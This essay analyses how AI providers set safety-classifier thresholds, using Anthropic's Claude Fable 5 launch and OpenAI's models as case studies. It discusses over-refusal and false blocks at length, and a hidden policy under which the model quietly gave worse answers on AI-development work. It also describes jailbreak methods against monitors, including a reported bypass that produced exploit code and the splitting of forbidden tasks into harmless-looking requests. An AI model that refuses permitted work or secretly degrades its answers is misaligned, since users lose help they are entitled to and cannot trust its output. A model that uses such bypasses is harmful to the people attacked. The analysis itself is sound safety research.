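A fallback works because a weaker model can handle many harmless requests well enough and gives less help to an attacker. Anthropic used fallbacks on Claude Fable 5. OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a prompt on a less capable model. It offered this with GPT-5.6 because Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and OpenAI knew they would also inconvenience harmless users.

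A model can also give a partial answer, with general information but no usable details. OpenAI trains its models to do this with a method called safe completions. According to Ball and Haupt's *Don't Walk the Line* (2025), the method rewards help within the rules and penalises answers that break them. A provider will probably lose less goodwill with partial answers than with refusals, because participants in the study by Zheng and colleagues reacted much better to partial answers.

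Ball and Haupt propose training the main model to avoid answers that the classifier finds hard to judge. Such answers score close to the threshold, where both false blocks and missed harms are most likely. Their method rewards answers for being useful and for getting a clearly safe or clearly harmful rating from the classifier. In tests on four small open-weight models, each paired with a classifier, harm ratings fell for all four. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the average rating fell from 0.19 to 0.04. Usefulness rose significantly for two models and did not change significantly for the other two. The method accepts clearly harmful answers only because the classifier will block them, so the training could make the model more harmful if someone ran it without the classifier.

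Pauses work less well for automated tasks. If OpenAI's monitor for agents pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review it and continue. For developers using the API, the task stops, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). These developers often have nobody watching who could approve the next step.

The provider can also let an answer through and review the account later. OpenAI's systems look for patterns across conversations, and the company may then watch an account more closely, restrict it or ban it. OpenAI reasons that someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated help with several steps, so detection after a few requests could still prevent the harm. Delayed review is much less useful when one answer is enough to cause harm. OpenAI acknowledges a similar weakness in its monitor for agents, which runs while they work and might not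 intervene until after a harmful action.

### What a cheaper false block does to the threshold

Under the cost rule, a provider should act when p > c ÷ (c + H). If a milder response stops harm just as well but halves c, the cost of a false block, the threshold also falls by about half when H is much larger than c. The table applies this to the invented example with normally distributed scores, for a provider that bears the full cost of false blocks and 1% of the cost of missed harms.

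| Cost of a false block | Provider's recall | Provider's false positive rate | Best recall for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 49% | 0.12% | 93% |
| $0.50 | 58% | 0.25% | 96% |
| $0.10 | 77% | 1.2% | 99% |

The provider still bears only 1% of the harm, but its classifier's recall moves closer to the best level for society. When the cost of each false block halves, the number of false blocks roughly doubles, so their total cost barely changes. Users as a group therefore gain little from the milder response in this case, and most of the benefit goes to potential victims.

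This works only if the response prevents the harm. If a fallback model still gives an attacker half as much help as the stronger model would, it prevents only half of H. If it also halves c, the two changes cancel out and the best threshold stays the same. The classifier catches as many harmful requests as before, but each catch prevents half as much harm.

Estimates of c can also be too optimistic. A user with a simple question may hardly notice a fallback, while a scientist who pays for the strongest model may lose the ability she needed. In a long task, one weak answer can spoil the steps that follow. OpenAI warns that Astra's checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks that don't seem directly related to cybersecurity. If a provider treats every fallback as nearly harmless, it will set its threshold too low for these users.

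### Trusted access

Trusted access programmes let a provider use different thresholds for different users. If harmful intent is a hundred times rarer among vetted users, a request that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful when it comes from the general public has about a 1 in 100,000 chance when it comes from a vetted user. Under the same cost rule, the provider might then block the request from the public but allow it from the vetted user. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk.

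Vetted access can have a large effect. OpenAI tested how often Astra would write code to exploit a security flaw, which security researchers may need to check whether the flaw is dangerous. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, an access level for vetted users. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the arbitrary cybersecurity requests in a separate test.

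Vetting some users can also justify stricter treatment of everyone else. Suppose security researchers receive a tenth of all false blocks but bear half their total cost, because the blocks interrupt valuable work. If all the researchers move to trusted access, the average cost of the remaining false blocks falls from $1 to about 56 cents. The provider then has a reason to lower the blocking threshold for other users.

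Anyone who can't get through the vetting is worse off after that change. OpenAI's biology programme accepts organisations, so a student or an independent researcher may be unable to join. Individuals can apply for the cybersecurity programme, but must verify their identity and use extra account security, and OpenAI restricts access in places it considers high-risk. A provider that decides how strict to be by assuming legitimate experts have another route will underestimate the harm to those who don't. Vetting can also fail to keep out the wrong people, and OpenAI lists stolen trusted accounts among the threats it plans for.

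### How providers use the gains

Suppose a better classifier raises the average score of harmful conversations in the invented example from 3 to 4 and leaves the scores of harmless ones unchanged. The costs are the original ones, and the provider again bears 1% of the harm.

| Threshold policy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier, lowest cost to the provider | 49% | 0.12% |
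| New classifier, same recall as before | 49% | 0.003% |
| New classifier, lowest cost to the provider | 80% | 0.08% |
| New classifier, same false positive rate as before | 83% | 0.12% |
| New classifier, lowest cost to society | 98% | 2.3% |

Even a provider that considers only its own costs would use most of this improvement to raise recall, because catching each additional harm now requires fewer false blocks. Missed harms would fall from 51 a day to about 20. But a product team that aimed only to reduce complaints could keep recall at 49% and cut false blocks from about 12,000 a day to fewer than 300. The team could truthfully report a large improvement in accuracy even though the provider would miss as much harm as before.

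When Anthropic calibrates classifiers to a fixed false positive rate, any improvement goes into recall. But its results for the older design and the 2026 system suggest that the improvements reduced refusals and probably also increased resistance to attack. The fall in computing costs could also help, because a provider has less reason to reserve its best classifiers for a few models when they require 1% extra compute.

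OpenAI has recently accepted more false blocks. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested the safeguarded versions of Sol and Astra. Astra refused or blocked 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, and 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. These figures combine the model's own refusals with blocks, so they don't show how far OpenAI moved any one threshold. Before the launch, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and that it would keep adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

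## Claude Fable 5: how one provider moved its thresholds in 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards it knew were stricter than ideal, and changed them several times over the next three months. Some changes increased false blocks and others reduced them. The table sorts the changes by whether Anthropic moved the threshold, made the classifier more accurate or changed what its policy allowed. Anthropic's posts describe a boundary between allowed and blocked requests but give no numerical thresholds, so "moving the threshold" here means widening or narrowing the safety margin.

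| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did | Kind of change | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launched with almost all biology blocked and a wide margin in cybersecurity | Policy line and threshold | More than on earlier models |
| 11 June | Made hidden limits on AI development work visible | Response to a flag | More, according to Anthropic |
| 1 July | Added a classifier aimed at a reported bypass | Retraining that also widened blocking | More in routine coding |
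| August | Rewrote the biology rules and retrained the classifier | Accuracy and threshold | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Allowed more vulnerability finding and updated the cybersecurity classifier | Policy line and accuracy | About 60% fewer interventions per session |

### A launch with almost all biology blocked

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, its first model at this level of capability, only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. On 9 June, it released a successor in two forms. Mythos 5 went to the vetted group, and Fable 5, the same model with extra classifiers, went to everyone. If a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user received a notice.

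Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company was no longer sure this was enough, because its models had become better at real laboratory problems and it worried about well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes an exercise in which teams of biologists and language-model experts designed a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease did better than all three teams that had one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, but it was less sure of this than it had been for earlier models.

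Anthropic changed its policy line when it extended the blocks from weapons questions to dual-use research. It also blocked ordinary biology as a safety margin. The company expected many false blocks and accepted them because its stated priority was to release Fable safely "as soon as we could, even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". The system card says Anthropic put robustness and coverage first and would improve precision after launch.

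The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This rate is hard to compare with the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's January system refused, because a session can contain many queries. If every session had 20 exchanges and the flags were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges, or five times the January rate. This is only a rough guide, because real flags cluster and some of them were correct.

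A biologist using Fable would see a biology fallback almost every time, though someone who used it only to write software might never see one. According to the security magazine CSO, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, found that Fable rerouted his routine work on incident response and basic forensics. Anthropic's written policy, published in July, lists incident response as benign, so these were false blocks by the company's own definition. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of biology questions that triggered a fallback "sometimes comically" broad. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other users had sessions stop mid-task.

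### How the safety margin works

In cybersecurity, Anthropic made the safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. According to Anthropic, a wide margin catches more harmful requests and also makes the classifier harder to trick.

For example, suppose a harmful request scores 0.95, and an attacker finds a disguise that lowers its score to 0.60. A classifier with a threshold of 0.80 would let the disguised request through. A threshold of 0.40 would block it, but would also block every harmless request that scored between 0.40 and 0.80. The same disguise could still get a borderline request past the stricter classifier, but the answer would be much less useful to the attacker.

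Anthropic therefore groups jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get around a model's safeguards, by how far past the boundary they reach. A minor jailbreak reaches only into the margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. By this account, a successful jailbreak can be fairly harmless if the margin is wide, so counting jailbreaks is a poor way to judge a classifier.

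With the wide margin, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 undisguised attempts in a test where the model was asked to exploit known flaws in a browser component. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so the model had often been working on the task for some time. More than 1,000 hours of outside testing under a reward programme produced no universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

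### The hidden limits on AI development

The first version of the system card also described a safeguard that users would not notice. It applied to work on frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing chips for machine learning. Fable would give less effective help with these requests rather than switch to another model, according to the original text quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026). For example, Anthropic could alter the prompt or adjust the model's internal activations.

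Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). On a service with 10 million conversations a day, 0.03% would be 3,000.

Jonathon Ready, who runs a small travel website, objected that ordinary companies now train AI models too. He had trained one to rank his site's search results. If Claude gave him bad advice about it, he couldn't tell whether Claude had made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden restriction had applied. Willison disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

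Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Those developers are also its competitors, and Mowshowitz describes the restriction as a way to stop rivals from using Fable for advanced machine learning. Anthropic could have had both motives. Another classifier on Fable screens for distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers, and each case it misses harms Anthropic directly.

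The cost argument implies strict blocking in this situation, because the provider bears much more of the loss when a missed case helps a competitor than when one helps someone attack a stranger. Hiding the safeguard also reduces the provider's share of the harm from false blocks. A user who gets a poor answer without knowing why may waste a day on it, but is less likely to complain about the safeguard or cancel over it. The provider therefore has a reason to restrict more than would be best for society, at least until users find out.

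They found out on launch day, because Anthropic had disclosed the policy in the system card. By 11 June the company had changed it so that flagged requests fell back visibly to an Opus model. Willison attributes the reversal to "widespread outrage from the research community".

Anthropic said that visible safeguards would mean more false positives. This is probably because attackers can learn from a visible fallback which requests the classifier catches, so the classifier needs a wider margin to stay hard to evade. Users would be interrupted more often, but they would know when it happened and could take the work to another model. That is probably better for Ready, since a wrong answer that looks like honest help can do more damage than an obvious fallback.

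### Export controls and the July classifier

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable that bypassed its safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The order required Anthropic to cut off access for foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

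Anthropic considered the bypass minor. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model could write the same demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company described the work as routine defence that Fable blocked only because it fell within the safety margin.

Anthropic still worked with the government to train a new classifier for this behaviour. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

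The 99% figure measures how well the classifier stops one known technique, and recall on other attacks could be much lower. The increase in false blocks suggests that Anthropic reached 99% at least partly by blocking more requests that resembled the reported behaviour, and not only by making the classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Blocking more of these requests has much the same effect as lowering the threshold for them.

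These extra blocks may have prevented very little harm. When the classifier fires, Opus 4.8 takes over, which was among the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. An attacker could therefore perhaps get the same information from the fallback, and legitimate programmers would lose the better model.

The bypass was extremely expensive for Anthropic, however, because its most capable public model was unavailable for almost three weeks. If the company's assessment is right, its loss was far greater than the harm from the missed requests, so the third premise of the cost argument fails here. A provider that expects this kind of response has a strong reason to block anything that might look alarming in a demonstration, even if the same help is available elsewhere.

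That assessment comes from Anthropic, whose product the government had restricted, and officials may have worried about what else the technique could unlock. Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak was serious enough to act on, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. Government testing before a launch could push a provider to block more strictly, even if no user has been harmed.

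### The August change to biology

Until August, Fable's biology classifier remained very broad. That month, Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Users could now ask Fable about laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork with far fewer interruptions, and doctors could get more help with clinical questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

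Anthropic continued to block research that could help with both medicine and weapons. Its example is live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Anthropic therefore mainly narrowed the margin around the research it still blocked and used a classifier that was better at recognising harmless questions.

Recall could have fallen with almost no effect on the 85% figure. Suppose the old classifier caused 10,000 biology fallbacks in a week, 10 of them for dangerous requests. An 85% reduction would leave 1,500 fallbacks, which might include all 10 dangerous requests or only five.

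Anthropic says that perfecting the classifier before launch would have delayed Fable by weeks or months. The first version was in use for about two months, including the suspension, which fits the plan Anthropic announced in June to start with broad blocks and narrow them as the classifiers improved.

### Version 5.1 and vulnerability finding

On 1 September Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 as its most capable public model and announced another reduction in cybersecurity blocks. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* called it a 60% reduction in false positives, but Logan Kelly, writing for the software company Waxell, quoted Anthropic as telling users of its coding tool, Claude Code, to expect "around 60% fewer interventions per session" on average.

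The two descriptions aren't equivalent, because an intervention can be correct. The difference matters here because Anthropic also changed what it intended to block. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 says that anyone may now use Fable to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Fable still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which more often come from attackers who don't have the source code.

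As an invented example, suppose a group of users had 100 interventions a week before the update, 30 of them triggered by searches for vulnerabilities in source code. Allowing those searches would cut the total to 70 even if the classifier didn't improve. A better classifier might then remove another 30 false alarms on ordinary defensive work. The total would fall by 60%, but half of that drop would come from the policy change. Anthropic's headline figure doesn't show how the real reduction divides between the two.

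Under the July policy, Anthropic wanted to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models couldn't find, and to allow many searches for easier ones. This meant a request could become acceptable just because competitors' models improved. The September rule instead depends mainly on whether the user has the source code, which is probably easier for a classifier to recognise.

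The change also had a good safety rationale. In Anthropic's test on open-source software, Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of trials, compared with 79.4% for Opus 5. Opus 5 was already public and allowed such searches, so blocking them on Fable would have prevented little. Fable 5.1 continued to block attempts to turn flaws into attacks, where the gap between the models was larger. Mythos 5.1 achieved the most serious level of exploit on 17 targets, compared with four for Opus 5.

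The classifier seems to have improved too. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5. The policy had always allowed secure coding and repairing known flaws, so a policy change can't explain fewer blocks on those tasks.

Anthropic still kept what it called a "wider safety margin" for version 5.1 because that model was more capable, apparently compared with Opus 5. So a provider can reduce a model's false blocks and still choose to be stricter with it than with its other models.

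Version 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable kept strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing legitimate work in those fields could apply for Mythos through recently expanded verification programmes. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two differ only in that Mythos has more permissive safeguards. Anthropic cut Fable's price to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth below Fable 5's launch price.

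### What happened to recall

The evidence on missed harm is much better for cybersecurity than for biology. The footnotes to Anthropic's launch post explain how it scored the model's hacking abilities, but don't report the classifiers' recall. The 407 flags in 410 attempts are a kind of recall figure, but nobody in that test was trying to hide the task.

For version 5.1, Anthropic tested recall on a set of harmful cybersecurity requests and reports that the classifiers "fully saturate" it, meaning they caught essentially everything. The September loosening therefore did not visibly reduce recall on this test. But a saturated test can't show which of two classifiers is better, and two that both catch every plain request could still differ greatly on disguised ones.

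Anthropic also had an automated attacker try to complete hacking tasks. The attacker could make up to 400 calls to the model and backtrack when it was blocked. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. This is more useful evidence than the saturated test because the attacker could adapt.

Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and got no working attack from it alone, but its human testers found a remaining weakness. In ten cases, they split a forbidden task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those cases produced a working exploit, but a less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced similar results on their own.

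The system card contains one direct comparison in which Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5, though it concerns the model's own refusals. Without classifiers or special instructions, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests, down from 96.94% for Fable 5. On Anthropic's consumer website, where the model receives safety instructions, both scored about 99.5%. The tests covered subjects such as illegal drugs and violence, so they provide little evidence about the biology and cybersecurity classifiers. But they show that missed harm can increase without anyone changing a classifier's threshold.

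There is no comparable evidence for biology from before and after the August update, and Anthropic used the same biology safeguards for version 5.1. Anthropic said the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful requests, which could mean 99% or 90% of them, so there is no way to tell whether the update let through more dangerous requests.

### Commercial pressure in both directions

The launch is a clear exception to the prediction that providers will prefer missed harms to false blocks. Anthropic knowingly blocked almost an entire science on its best public model, but this let it sell the model sooner. Even if the blocks had cost Anthropic 5% of Fable's revenue, sixty days of blocking would have cost only as much as a three-day delay.

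The simple version of the cost argument covers only where a provider sets the threshold for a model already on sale. Anthropic was instead comparing a launch with strict blocking to a later launch. Launching with strict blocking can be more profitable than waiting if most customers rarely need the blocked subjects.

Profit alone doesn't explain why Anthropic ruled out a launch with weak safeguards, since a provider that cared only about immediate sales could have chosen one. Anthropic had its own risk policy, and it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before launch. It may also have feared a scandal or government action. All of these would make a missed harm worse for the company, and it isn't clear from the launch decision which mattered most.

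Commercial pressure is a plausible reason for the later loosening. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models. He said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. These users can switch models unusually easily, so they may not be typical customers, but a provider would especially fear losing them.

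On the day of the launch, before most users could complain, Anthropic promised to reduce false blocks, so complaints may have sped up the plan but didn't create it. A better classifier would also have reduced blocks on defensive coding, and the automated attacks showed no clear loss of resistance in cybersecurity.

In biology, Anthropic first relaxed the blocks on health and education, where many ordinary users had complained and the danger was low. A company would start there whether it wanted to please customers or to lift the mistaken blocks that were safest to remove. Professional biology would be a better test of motive, because drug companies are valuable customers and some of their work is dangerous. Anthropic kept those requests blocked on Fable and offered vetted researchers a separate route, which protected some of the revenue without loosening the safeguards for everyone else.

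## How strictness should change with the severity of the harm

Anthropic blocked almost all biology on Fable 5 at launch because a missed request in that field could do far more damage than one in most others. Under the cost rule, a provider should block more readily as the harm gets worse. But the best threshold also depends on how often people try to cause the harm, and attempts at the worst harms may be very rare.

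### Severity and frequency

The table applies the rule to the invented example with normally distributed scores. A false block costs $1, and each threshold minimises the total cost to society.

| Cost of a missed harm | Harmful conversations | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 49% | 0.12% |
| $100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 93% | 6.7% |
| $10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 51% |
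| $10 million | 1 in 10 million | 93% | 6.7% |

The last row has the same threshold as the second because the harm is 100 times worse but 100 times rarer. Severity multiplied by frequency gives the average harm per conversation if the provider blocks nothing. That average is one cent for the $1,000 harm, $1 for the $100,000 harm, $100 for the common $10 million harm and $1 for the rare $10 million harm. A $100 harm that occurs in 1 conversation in 100 also averages $1, so a mild harm can call for the same strictness if it is common enough.

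The base rate of a harm affects how many conversations the provider should block, even though it doesn't appear in the formula p > c ÷ (c + H). With a $10 million harm, the provider should block any conversation with more than about a 1 in 10 million chance of being harmful, however rare the harm is. But when the harm is rarer, the same classifier score corresponds to a lower probability, so fewer conversations reach that threshold.

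Nobody would pay for a service that blocked half of all harmless conversations. A provider can avoid this by being strict only where grave harm could occur. Suppose 1% of conversations are about biology, all the harmful ones are among them, and a topic classifier picks them out perfectly. Harmful conversations then make up 1 in 1,000 biology conversations. If a second classifier separates harmful from harmless biology as well as the classifier in the example, the best policy for a $10 million harm blocks 94% of harmless biology conversations, which is less than 1% of all traffic. This approach resembles what Anthropic did in June.

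A small loss of recall can be very expensive when the harm is severe. If a provider bears the full cost of false blocks but only 1% of a $10 million harm, it acts as if the harm cost $100,000 and chooses 93% recall instead of 99.9%. With 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, its classifier misses almost seven a day instead of about one every eight days. The total cost to society rises from about $6.3 million a day to $67 million.

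### How much recall extra strictness buys

The same calculation works on measured error rates, even though real classifiers' scores aren't perfectly normally distributed. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports recall at several thresholds for a classifier before and after extra training. The figures below are for 105 harmful requests that the main model had answered, so the classifier was the remaining defence.

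| False positive rate on ordinary conversations | Recall before training | Recall after training | False positive rate after training, on harmless prompts that look harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| 1% | 24% | 88% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 62% | 96% | 17.7% |
| 10% | 68% | 97% | 25.8% |

Raising the trained classifier's false positive rate from 0.1% to 1% adds 28 percentage points of recall. If 1 conversation in 100,000 is harmful and a false block costs $1, the increase is worthwhile when a missed harm costs more than about $3,200. Going from 5% to 10% adds only one point, so a missed harm would have to cost more than about $500,000 to justify the increase. One point is roughly one request out of 105, so the $500,000 figure is very approximate.

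The extra strictness would affect people such as security staff and biologists, who often send harmless prompts that look dangerous. As the last column shows, at a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary conversations, the trained classifier flags almost 18% of these prompts.

*Reasoning's Razor* says that real deployments often need false positive rates below 1%. A provider that applied this limit to every harm would accept the same false positive rate for insults as for weapons. To be stricter about more severe harms, it needs a separate threshold for each kind of harm, and therefore a separate score for each.

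*Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes a classifier that provides such scores for 14 categories, although its main test used only the highest of the 14 scores and a single threshold. When it flagged at most 5% of harmless answers, the classifier caught 93.2% of harmful answers overall and 94.9% of those about non-sexual risks to children. The next best classifiers caught only 42% in that category. A single threshold can thus leave recall very low for a serious harm because the classifier recognises that harm poorly.

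A higher classifier score doesn't necessarily mean a more serious harm. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) found that specialised safety classifiers often flagged harmless prompts while missing openly harmful ones, and that general models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked severity better. Those models are old now, but a provider would still need to check that its classifier's scores rise with severity before using them to set thresholds.

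### OpenAI's recall and precision

OpenAI published error rates for both stages of its biology cascade in the GPT-5 system card. The figures came from tests for ChatGPT agent, an earlier product that used the same classifiers.

| Classifier | What it had to recognise | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Any biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous biology, on hard cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |

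OpenAI accepted that favouring recall would sometimes block safe uses. For every 1,000 dangerous cases in the hard test, the reasoning monitor would miss 162 and wrongly flag about 457 harmless cases, or nearly three false flags per miss. That ratio depends on the mix of cases in the test, so it is a poor guide to how many false blocks OpenAI would accept to stop one dangerous answer.

The topic classifier's 96% is its recall on biology conversations of any kind. Its recall on dangerous requests could be lower if a disguised request for a weapon is more likely to be missed than a homework question. The reasoning monitor's 83.8% could underestimate its recall in use, because the test was harder than plain requests, or overestimate it, because a real attacker could invent something the testers hadn't tried.

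For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity across the whole cascade, without giving precision. In biology, the system caught 87.7% of harmful prompts and 89.7% of harmful answers. If these figures describe the same conversations and the errors were independent, checking both sides would catch 98.7%, compared with the measured 94.8%. The same calculation for cybersecurity gives 94.9%, far above the measured 80.6%. So a request that gets past one check seems quite likely to get past the other, and a provider can't reach very high recall just by adding similar checks.

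The lower recall in cybersecurity fits OpenAI's view at the time that dual-use help in that field did more good than harm. But it doesn't prove that OpenAI deliberately chose a looser threshold, because the test cases differed and harmful cybersecurity requests may be harder to recognise.

OpenAI has also tested how the models themselves respond to biology requests of different severity. These results leave out the classifiers.

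| Model | Safe responses to severe requests | Safe responses to dual-use requests | Benign requests not wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on severe requests than on dual-use ones, the opposite of what the cost rule recommends. GPT-5.4 was safer but wrongly refused 30% of benign requests. From Sol to Astra, OpenAI cut unsafe responses proportionally more on severe requests (from 5.7% to 0.2%) than on dual-use ones (from 8.9% to 3.0%), while wrong refusals doubled, but only to 2.2%.

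### The BioTIER results

SecureBio's benchmark, BioTIER, also sorts requests by severity. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe 542 prompts written by 15 experts with doctorates:

- 249 ask for help that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as evading the checks that companies make on DNA orders. Models should refuse these for almost everyone.
- 149 concern legitimate research that someone could misuse. Models should refuse the public but may answer vetted scientists.
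- 144 are harmless, and models should always answer them. Many are deliberately close to the boundary.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the 398 prompts in the first two groups and Sol refused 66.2%, a difference of about 67 prompts. Astra also refused 4.7% of the harmless prompts, compared with 1% for Sol, a difference of about five prompts.

Whether that exchange was worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of error is and how common harmful requests are. If 1 in 10,000 real biology requests were harmful and the error rates were the same as in the test, Astra's extra strictness would be worthwhile if a missed harm were at least 2,200 times as bad as a false refusal. Helping someone with a weapon easily meets that threshold, but answering a question about ordinary virus research may not.

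The 82.9% figure doesn't show how well Astra handled the most dangerous requests. Astra might have refused all 249 of them and only 54% of the research requests, or all of the research requests and only 73% of the most dangerous ones. These results would be very different for a provider trying to prevent a catastrophe.

An average can also hide a gap in one subject. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models and found that most answered every request on one theme, which the researchers don't name for safety reasons. That theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the four strictest models' failures. An attacker interested in it would have met few refusals from models that refused about 95% of risky requests overall.

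Each BioTIER prompt was a single message, and nobody tried to get past a refusal with a jailbreak, so the refusal rates don't measure recall against a determined attacker. Any substantive answer counted as a failure, even if it was wrong or useless, so an answered prompt is not necessarily a harm. Astra's 4.7% rate of wrong refusals is not an estimate for ordinary users, because so many of the harmless prompts are borderline. It may be closer to what a virologist would experience.

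Across the 52 models, refusals of risky prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also wrongly refused almost a quarter of the harmless prompts. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* explains that the strictest models mostly made these mistakes close to the boundary, and suggests that a clearer definition of dangerous biology would reduce them. If so, the policy's definition needs refining as well as the refusal threshold.

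A lax provider can become much stricter without refusing many more harmless prompts. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate for risky prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the rate at which it answered harmless ones changed by no more than about two percentage points. In May, none of its refusals came from Google's programming interface, which is outside the model itself; in July, almost all of them did. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusal rate for risky prompts fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. Scores from different months may therefore reflect quite different safeguards, even under the same model name.

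### Self-harm, harassment and sexual content

A harassing message usually does much less damage than a biological weapon, but it is far more common. Under the cost rule, the threshold for harassment could therefore also be fairly low, particularly if a false block only makes someone reword a joke. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to ask a model for sexual content involving children, so false blocks do little harm in total and a provider can be very strict. Sexual content involving adults is often legal, and many requests for it are harmless.

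Published safety results don't always improve with the severity of the harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the model gave safe answers in 80.3% of hard cases involving threatening harassment, 85.4% involving sexual content about minors, 90.8% involving self-harm intent and 98.9% involving extremism. These figures measure the model's own answers, not a classifier's decisions. OpenAI also made the test deliberately difficult, so the differences may reflect how hard each set of cases was more than how strict OpenAI wanted to be.

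A provider can respond to signs of self-harm in several ways, and each response should have its own threshold. Suppose showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it costs 10 cents, and showing it to someone at risk prevents $1,000 of harm on average. The provider should then show it whenever the chance of risk is above 1 in 10,000. If a mistaken call to the police costs $5,000 and a justified one prevents $100,000 of harm, the provider should call only when the chance is above about 5%. A provider with only one threshold would either call the police far too often or show the helpline number far too rarely.

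### Users under 18

The same answer can do more harm to a teenager than to an adult. For users it believes are under 18, OpenAI sets stricter limits on subjects including sexual content, eating disorders, emotional reliance and age-restricted goods. In August 2026, OpenAI published its first dedicated tests of how its models treat teenagers. Astra later scored higher than Sol in all six test categories, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges.

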